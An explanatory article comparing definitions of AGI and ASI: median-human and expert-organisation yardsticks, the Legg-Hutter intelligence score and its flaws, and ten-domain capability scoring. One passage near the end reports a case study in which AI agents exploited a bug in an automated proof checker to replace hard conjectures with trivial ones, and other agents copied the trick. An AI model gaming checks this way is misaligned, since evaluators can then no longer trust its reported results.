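# The median human and the expert organisation as yardsticks for AGI and ASI

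## What a definition of AGI or ASI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as writing a report or checking a proof. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general AI far above human level. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, forecasters predict when each will arrive, and many people who worry about AI expect the risks to rise sharply when AI reaches one or the other. But neither term has a generally accepted definition. Most writers agree on the rough meanings but disagree about how capable a "human-level" system must be and which humans to compare it with.

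Whether AGI already exists can depend on the definition used. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already were AGI because they could discuss many topics, work in several languages and pick up a new task from a few examples. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues gave the same generation of models only the lowest of their grades, "Emerging AGI", because a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong has range without enough skill. The two groups used different rules for applying the term but seem to have differed little about what ChatGPT could do.

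A yardstick for AGI or ASI is a rule that specifies a set of tasks, a group of people to compare the AI with, and a threshold the AI has to reach. A complete yardstick also specifies what counts as one system, since software can run as a single copy or as a million. Many definitions omit this.

### Narrow and general systems

The word "general" sets AGI apart from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Each outperforms people at its one task but can't do unrelated work, such as drafting a letter. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore rules both out as superintelligences, however far above human level they are in their own domains.

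Morris and colleagues turn the distinction into a grid with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue are near the top of the narrow column, at the level of the best 1% of skilled players. The ChatGPT of 2023 is at the bottom of the general column, at about the level of an unskilled human. Performance alone can't show which of these systems is closer to AGI, because AGI is a position in the general column and a program doesn't become more general by getting better at Go.

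The general column also includes metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. These matter for breadth because a system that can learn may reach tasks nobody trained it for, whereas one assembled from a hundred narrow programs would be limited to the tasks those programs cover.

### Where the two terms come from

ASI is a more ambitious idea than AGI, and an older one. The British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good set the bar at the cleverest person because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine past that bar could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".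 The philosopher Nick Bostrom also compared machines with outstanding individuals in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Bostrom defined a "superintelligence" as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills.

Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in a warning about future arms races. His AGI rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, and could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. The term did not spread at the time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that "Real AI" looked too controversial, and that Shane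 Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" by email. "Strong AI" was another option, but philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of Deep Blue. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

Goertzel was never quite happy with the word "general", since any real system will be better at some problems than at others. A definition still has to say how much breadth is enough. Good and Bostrom compare the machine with the best individuals, and Gubrud compares it with whatever human mind a job needs. None of these early texts uses a median person or an organisation of experts as a yardstick, as Genewein and colleagues do for AGI and ASI respectively.

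### The choices inside a definition

A definition first has to specify which tasks count. Most definitions include only cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues treat physical skill as something that adds to a system's generality but isn't required. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed a set of tests that includes cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a system would need a robot body to pass. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable ...", so the labour market determines which tasks count. Morris and colleagues point out that this may not cover all of intelligence, because some things that require intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price.

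Whether a system counts as AGI or ASI can depend on words like "most" and "virtually all". A system that reaches the required level on 60 of 100 listed tasks meets a definition that requires "most" tasks but fails one that requires "virtually all". The result might also depend on who wrote the list. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that grades families of AGI definitions, objects that the party claiming success usually picks the tasks, and can widen or narrow the set after seeing the results. This is a good objection to a list that a company draws up for its own product, but a much weaker one to a list that outsiders fix in advance.

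A definition also has to specify the reference group, meaning the people the AI is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in education, culture and available tools. It concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. Even if most of this is right, a definition can still compare AI with humans if it says which humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly, people who finished high school), working on the same tasks as the AI with the same instructions and tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues compare an AI only with skilled adults, meaning those who already have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing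 counts only people who are literate and fluent in English.

Whether an AI outperforms the median human depends on which group of people it is compared with. A score's percentile is the percentage of the group that scores below it. The median is the middle score, or 50th percentile, with half the group below it and half above. Suppose nine adults take a Spanish translation test marked out of 100. Six know little or no Spanish and score 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 12. The other three speak it and score 60, 75 and 90. The median of all nine is the fifth score, 10. An AI that scores 65 beats seven of the nine people, which puts it at about the 78th percentile and far above the median. Among the three Spanish speakers, the median is 75, so the same AI beats only one person and is below the median.

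"Median human-level" can describe a low bar or a fairly high one. The median human is also usually a different person for each task, since the middle scorer in Spanish is unlikely to be the middle scorer in arithmetic. A system that reached the median on every task would have more even abilities than almost anyone alive.

Requiring a higher percentile within the same group makes a yardstick stricter, and so does keeping the median but admitting only more capable people to the group. Morris and colleagues vary the percentile. They compare systems with skilled adults and grade a system "Competent" at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, "Exceptional" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, comes closer to restricting the group. It uses "AGI" for AI that can take over the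 great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even on complex projects that last for months.

Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several targets that forecasters use, including an AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human and one that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. These could arrive at different times, and a reader who sees only "AGI by 2035" in a headline cannot tell which the forecaster meant. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, applies the label to three levels of capability, from a "weak" AGI at average human level to a "full" AGI that works on its own, at or beyond expert level, on roughly everything people do with their minds.

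A definition also has to specify whether many copies working together count as one system. Gubrud noted in 1997 that an intelligent machine, unlike a person, could be copied without twenty years of schooling, and that its owners could network the copies to work on one large problem. Genewein and colleagues add that a copy can include the system's memories, so copying one experienced system a thousand times gives a thousand experienced workers. They allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Bostrom also accepts a network of computers as one superintelligence, but does not count companies or the scientific community. In Bostrom's view, they are not intellects, and they do badly at many things a single brain does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time.

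Whether copies of a system should count depends partly on the task. A million copies of an AI that translates exactly as well as a median professional translator could get through more text than any translation agency, but each page would still read like a median translator's work. The copies are superhuman on a task where volume decides the result, but may be no better than a single copy on one where only the quality of the best page counts. Whether speed and cost should count also depends partly on the task. *The Relativity of AGI* makes the fair criticism that talk of human-level AI comes with no fixed budget of resources. A system that needs a year and a warehouse of computers to match an afternoon of human work has matched it only in a sense.

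### Six definitions side by side

The table compares six definitions on these choices, in order from AGI to ASI. "Left open" means the definition's wording does not settle the point.

| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Threshold | One system or many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | The median human | Roughly equal | One system against one person |
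| AGI, *A Definition of AGI* | The range of human cognitive skills | A well-educated adult | Match or exceed (a score of 100%) | Left open |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans", group left open | Outperform at most of it | Left open |
| AGI, METR | Non-physical work, including months-long projects | Experts | Automate the vast majority at expert level | Left open |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | Practically every field | The best human brains | Much smarter | One computer or a network |
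| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks and domains | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Exceed | One system, possibly of millions of instances |

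## The rough pair: a median human for AGI, a large expert organisation for ASI

The first and last definitions in the table are a pair that Genewein and colleagues use as the starting point and destination in a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They consider four routes between the two: more computing power and data, new methods, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves AI. They describe both definitions as informal and leave finer gradings to others.

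### The bar for AGI

Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, or more concretely, one that performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the grade "Competent" in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, although that scheme compares AI only with skilled adults.

An AGI defined by the median human would not resemble an average person. AI is already far better than people at many tasks but lacks generality, so the first AGI will probably be superhuman in many respects. An AI becomes AGI when enough of its weaker abilities have reached the human median, however strong its other abilities are by then.

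The report's glossary uses the phrase "(Minimal) Artificial General Intelligence", and the summary describes AGI as reaching at least median performance on "a very broad set" of cognitive tasks. A very broad set need not include "most" cognitive tasks. A thousand tasks would be a very broad set, but they might be a small share of all the cognitive tasks people do.

### The bar for ASI

An ASI has to reliably exceed the performance of large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues say that, at a minimum, it should be able to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. That is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation.

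Over ten years, 20,000 experts put 200,000 years of work into one problem, or about 5,000 full careers. Some tasks need effort on this scale. No one could design a modern passenger aircraft alone, but a large company can do it in several years. An ASI would have to produce a better design than the company could.

Only the AGI definition includes the word "cognitive", so under a strict reading, an ASI would also have to outperform people at physical tasks such as plumbing. This is probably not the intention, since the abstract describes ASI as more "cognitively capable" than large organisations.

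The definition includes the 2010 condition because people become more capable as their technology improves. An engineer with a computer can finish calculations in seconds that once took a room of clerks months, and a student with a textbook can learn in a term what took researchers decades to work out. A bar set only at "better than human experts" therefore rises over time. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building their own ASI and giving it the task, so no AI could ever count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues prevent this by limiting the organisation to 2010 technology and ten years, which they judge too little to build an ASI.

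The cut-off may still leave room for narrow AI. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players only six years after 2010, and the company that built it was much smaller than the imagined organisation. If the organisation may invent new tools during its ten years, it could build a similar program to play Go, and an ASI would then have to beat that program. The definition does not settle whether the organisation may invent such tools, which matters a good deal for board games and much less for tasks that no narrow program can do.

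A larger group does not always perform better. Ten thousand people voting on every move would probably play worse chess than the best player among them, so an AI that beat them would have shown little. Genewein and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they define "collective" performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group with members from the entire human population could achieve, either through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. If P(S, t) is how well a team S does at task t, the bar for t is the highest value of P(S, t) over all the teams that the organisation could form, including teams of one. The best team for chess is the organisation's champion playing alone, while the best team for aircraft design might be five thousand engineers. Any system that clears the bar on a task has therefore also beaten the best individual at it.

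The bar for ASI is this high partly to avoid an argument about what counts as one system. Suppose a model is no better than a good engineer, but its owner runs a million copies and together they outperform every engineering company. If the bar were the best individual engineer, people could argue about whether to compare that engineer with one copy or with all of them. Genewein and colleagues count all the copies as one ASI, so they compare them with a large organisation of human experts. They think AI might well reach ASI this way, through groups of AGI systems.

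But setting the bar for ASI this high leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. A system that worked at expert level, and no higher, in medicine, law, physics and most other fields would be well above the median human. Its expertise would be broader than any person's, but it might still do worse than a large organisation. Genewein and colleagues write that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI, but they don't name it. METR would call it AGI, provided that it could also manage projects that last for months.

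A different approach would define ASI by human obsolescence, the point at which people have nothing useful left to contribute. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), a paper on the limits of human generality, predicts that a person who merged with an advanced AI would eventually become a useless bottleneck. This test is attractive because it needs no imaginary organisation, only a comparison of the AI working alone with the AI working with human help. Its serious weakness is that usefulness depends on more than intelligence. A publisher may stop hiring translators because software is cheaper, even if the software translates less well. People may also remain useful beside a far more capable system, because a patient wants a human nurse or the law requires a human judge. Obsolescence could therefore come before superintelligence in some occupations and long after it in others.

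The wording of the ASI bar varies within the report.

| Where it appears | The human side of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Large organisations of humans, with no mention of experts or time |
| Main definition | Large collectives of human experts |
| Remark on technology | Tens of thousands of experts, ten years, one problem, 2010 technology |
| Summary | Large groups of (thousands of) experts, working for years |
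| Discussion of ASI's goals | Large organisations of experts, over an extended period |

These versions are not equally hard to beat. Two thousand experts working for three years do 6,000 years of work, about a thirtieth of the 200,000 in the example above. The summary also omits the 2010 condition, which reopens the loophole of letting the organisation build an ASI first. The discussion of goals describes an ASI as a system that regularly achieves what only such organisations can, so it would have to match them but not necessarily beat them. The remark on technology is the most specific version, so it is the one to use when a precise bar is needed.

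Even this version measures an AI only against people. An ASI would have to play chess better than the organisation, but not perfectly. Perfect play would take more computation than even a very advanced computer could manage. Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It could not send signals faster than light, and it would often have to wait for experiments because cells and chemical reactions take time.

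### The argument from a continuum

Genewein and colleagues never specify how many tasks "most" means, arguing that intelligence is a continuum. Suppose intelligence could be measured on a single continuous scale. AGI would be one region of that scale, and ASI another much higher up. Someone studying how AI might get from AGI to ASI needs the two regions to be far apart, but doesn't need to know exactly where either begins. Similarly, a historian can describe how villages grew into cities without deciding at what population a village becomes a town.

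The number they have in mind is the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both are also among the authors of the Google DeepMind report. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

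- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which means a task together with the world in which the agent does it. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each observation and reward that the agent might receive next.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1. "Computable" means that a computer program could work out the probabilities.
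- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer runs the program, so the formula assumes a fixed "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves the weight.
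- Υ (upsilon) is the score, the weighted sum over all the environments.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the setting with a coin game. Someone tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and the payment rule are the environment, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a different guess may do better, and an intelligent player would notice this after some rounds.

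The formula needs weights because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite total. Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is usually the best one to assume. A person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well in simple environments, so the weights raise its score.

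The score reflects the difference between narrow and general systems. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter point out that even a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, initially gives simpler ones a higher probability, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues use it to mark the upper end of the continuum, above any ASI that people could build.

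### Equal scores, different abilities

An agent's score doesn't show which tasks it is good at. Imagine a world with only three tasks. Number puzzles have a one-bit description, and translation and negotiation have two-bit descriptions, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. (A real translation task would need a vastly longer program.)

| | Number puzzles (weight 1/2) | Translation (weight 1/4) | Negotiation (weight 1/4) | Score |
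|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent A scores 0.4 + 0.05 + 0.05, and agent B scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2. Both total 0.5, the same as the median person. Agent B is above the median on two of the three tasks, so it meets the requirement of median level on "most" tasks and counts as AGI. Agent A is above the median on only one, so it does not. An agent with 1.0 on puzzles and 0.3 on each of the other tasks would also fail, even though its score of 0.65 is well above the median person's.

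Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that agents with similar scores can have very different abilities, unless the scores are at the maximum. Their two descriptions of AGI can therefore conflict. A system may reach the median human's place on the continuum without reaching the median human's level on most tasks, or the other way round.

### Problems with the score

Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and offer a definition of intelligence, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, since someone could construct a sequence with a hidden pattern that passes them all. They suggest estimating the score by testing agents in many randomly generated environments. This is a fair answer,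 because a continuum can exist even if nobody can measure a system's exact place on it. But the argument for coarse terms also depends on ASI scoring much higher than AGI, which remains an assumption without a way to calculate scores.

The choice of reference machine causes more trouble. The reference machine works like a programming language, and a task with a short description in one language may have a longer one in another. This is often harmless, because a translator program of fixed length can convert one language into another, so the two lengths never differ by more than a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a system which only predicts sequences makes at most a constant number of extra errors when the machine changes. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it also has to act. If its starting assumptions make an action look disastrous, it may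 never try the action and never discover the mistake.

A small change of machine can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a different machine needs one bit to describe translation and two bits to describe number puzzles. The weights of those two tasks swap, so agent A's score falls to 0.35 and agent B's rises to 0.65, even though neither agent has changed.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that, for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Other machines put AIXI close to the minimum. The proof uses an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and another leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, and all environments share the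 remaining 0.1% in their old proportions, an agent whose first action leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and one whose first action leads to hell scores below 0.001. AIXI therefore gets a low score if hell is placed behind whichever action it takes first.

This result also directly affects the continuum argument. On that machine, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. The agents form two clusters, so the idea that systems can fall anywhere on the scale is false.

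The machine is obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural. In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a good rule for which machines are natural. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that are easy to translate to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The distortion also doesn't have to be enormous to ruin the score. Cutting an environment's weight to a thousandth, as in the heaven-and-hell example, has the same effect as adding about ten bits to its program. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

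Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the score might reveal little about the tasks that people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the paper argues that the rest almost completely determine the score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, which is surely too short to describe a law exam or a pay negotiation. Any single environment above that length has a weight of less than 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), so a million such human tasks could together change an agent's score by less than 10^(−24). An AI could in principle go from failing all of them to mastering all of them with no visible change in its score. In practice, an AI that learned them would probably also get better in many simple environments, so its score might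 still rise, but the human tasks themselves would contribute almost nothing to the increase.

It isn't clear that people would score well either. Legg and Hutter suggest that a human might not do much better than some machine learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information. *Human ≠ AGI* goes further and concludes that the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any human on average over all possible problems. If that is right, AI passed the median human on this scale before ChatGPT existed, and Genewein and colleagues clearly mean something else by AGI. *Human ≠ AGI* also argues that a truly general AI would already be superintelligent, which would leave no gap between AGI and ASI. But this follows only if "general" means able to do everything, and Genewein and colleagues require AGI to be only about as general as a person.

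Genewein and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They write that their use of the score "is not literal" and that it helps them think about what happens as the set of tasks grows. Anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad can give more weight to tasks of current or future human interest, or exclude all others, though excluding them would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. They also concede that the choice of reference machine may cause trouble in practice as well as in theory.

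This reply deals with the technical objections but gives up most of the support the score was supposed to provide. If the set contains only human tasks, someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, as with every other definition of AGI. This leaves only the ordinary observation that systems can be more or less capable, and that a system able to outperform a whole research field is far above one that matches a median person. That is enough for a report about how AI might get from one to the other, but it doesn't settle whether a particular system near the lower boundary is AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig disagreed with Morris and colleagues about such a case in 2023, and the answer there depends on which tasks count and how many of them make up "most".

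### Why nobody can run the ASI test

Genewein and colleagues admit that their ASI bar would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks", because the tests would take very long and involve huge numbers of people. If 20,000 experts each earned $100,000 a year, one attempt at one problem would cost $20 billion, and an ASI has to win on virtually all tasks. The 2010 condition makes a literal test impossible, since today's experts can't forget what they have learned since then.

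Historical records can replace the experiment for some tasks. If a large research field worked on a problem throughout the 2010s without solving it, and an AI then solves it, the AI has outperformed something like the imagined organisation on that problem, although real fields are much less coordinated. But such records exist mainly for famous open problems, which are a small and unusual part of what people do.

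Genewein and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed another test that depends on a date. An AI would have to come up with general relativity using only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s. Unlike the 2010 condition, which limits what the people can use, this date limits what the AI knows. Researchers could at least attempt the test by training a model only on texts from before Einstein's discovery. But general relativity is a single achievement in physics and was largely the work of one person, so passing the test would not show that an AI has broad abilities or can outperform an organisation.

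Superhuman ability at a single task can be easy to measure. For example, two chess programs that no human could beat can play each other to determine which is stronger. Genewein and colleagues describe measuring general ability above human level as an unsolved problem. Their suggestions include contests between AI systems, tests that one AI writes for another, and open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Automated tests are quick, but AI systems may find ways to cheat. In one case study they describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Scientific progress is a better sign of general ability, but results are infrequent and slow to arrive.

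The choice of tasks also matters because people who gave an ASI only everyday work, such as answering email, might not notice that it was superintelligent.

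## AGI as matching people across cognitive abilities

To choose tasks for an intelligence test, psychologists usually start by grouping them by the ability each one needs. Repeating a phone number and putting nonsense words in alphabetical order both need working memory, for example, so a psychologist can use either to predict how someone will do on many similar tasks. Some AI researchers want to define AGI the same way. They would test a system on one ability at a time and call it AGI once it matches people on all of them.

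The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with 32 co-authors in October 2025. Its standard is a single well-educated adult, so an AGI would not need the combined knowledge of lawyers, surgeons and engineers. The definition leaves out physical skills and doesn't predict which jobs an AGI could do.

### Ten abilities and a hundred points

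The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence. It relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. More than a century of such studies led to a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major clinical IQ tests now follow this model, at least implicitly.

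In Hendrycks's version, each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and only a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
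| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a list of conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
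| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people believe 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. GPT-5 lost two of the points for induction and the one for adaptation. A grader can test adaptation by asking the model to sort cards by a secret rule and telling it only whether each attempt is right.

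Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in words rather than tying the score to a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Companies therefore can't raise a score just by training on the questions, but two careful graders might give the same system different totals.

GPT-4 did badly partly because it couldn't process images or sound. At least 28 of the 73 points it missed were for tasks involving one or the other, including all 8 that it missed in working memory. GPT-5 could process both to some extent and was much better at mathematics and reasoning. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories, because neither learned from its conversations after training.

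In August 2026, the official website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models released that year. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps. On a set of spatial reasoning tasks, for instance, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8% in May 2024 to 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. But Khoja and Hiscott thought long-term memory would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Adam Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made the forecast look safer.

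GPT-5's score of 57% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of people it outperformed. Some of the points are hard to get. The sample questions cover topics such as the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, and so fall short of the "well-educated adult" in the definition.

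### An average, a minimum or a count

Adding up the points amounts to averaging the ten domains, which can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 90% in every domain gets the same total as one that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Minimum | 90% | 0% |
| Domains passed, if the pass mark is 90% | 10 | 9 |
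| Domains passed, if the pass mark is 100% | 0 | 9 |

System B could write an excellent legal brief on Monday and not remember the client on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues use nearly the same example to warn that their total can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside it. They also warn about workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". For example, a user can paste the notes of every past meeting into system B's context window, the text a model can work with at once. But this is expensive, and it stops working when a job involves weeks of notes.

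The average limits how far a strength can make up for a weakness, because no domain is worth more than 10 points. GPT-5 already scored all 10 in mathematics, so a model that solved famous open problems would score no higher in that domain.

Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which supports using the minimum. But the minimum ignores every domain except the worst. A system that scored 10% in every domain would rank above system B, which is absurd for almost any purpose. The minimum would also give strange results for people. A deaf mathematician might score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence.

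Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise in a family of averages called generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p punish weak domains more heavily, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the minimum. At p = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, the geometric mean takes its place: multiply the n scores together and take the nth root. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure, and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, a point above the 57% in the table.)

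The low numbers fit the intuition that GPT-5 was further from AGI than 57% suggests, but they depend on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one thousandth would give 31% from the same test results. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. This is weak support, because the designers of a puzzle set decide how hard it is, and easier puzzles could have produced a score near the ordinary average.

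A count of domains passed is the closest of these to what people usually mean by breadth. It is easy to understand, and a high score in one domain can't make up for failure in another. But the count depends heavily on the pass mark. System A passes every domain if the mark is 90% and none if it is 100%, so a count means little unless the pass mark is reported with it. A tiny improvement near the pass mark can also add a whole domain to the count.

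The choice between the average, the minimum and the count makes no difference for a system with a perfect score, because the average can reach 100% only if all ten domains do. It matters when people use a lower score as a stand-in for AGI. A model with full marks in the other nine domains could pass Khoja's 95% mark with only slightly more than half the points for long-term memory storage.

The weights matter in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. But an equally weighted score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of their ten domains are kinds of memory. Merging these into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would give GPT-5 a score of 65%. Merging general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics instead, on the grounds that people learn all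 three at school, would give it 47%. GPT-5 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4 under all three schemes, so the progress between them is real, but Khoja and Hiscott's description of GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI" is much less secure.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that has no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten faculties:

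- Perception
- Generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- Attention
- Learning
- Memory
- Reasoning
- Metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking
- Executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches
- Problem solving
- Social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several other faculties. Memory is one faculty instead of three and includes knowledge of the world. Speed isn't a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would still measure it.

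They propose a three-stage test:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and developers should not see them in advance. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms, and show the ten percentages as a profile.

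These percentages are easier to interpret than a share of points. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier proposals lacked solid comparisons with human performance, which is a fair criticism of the 57% score.

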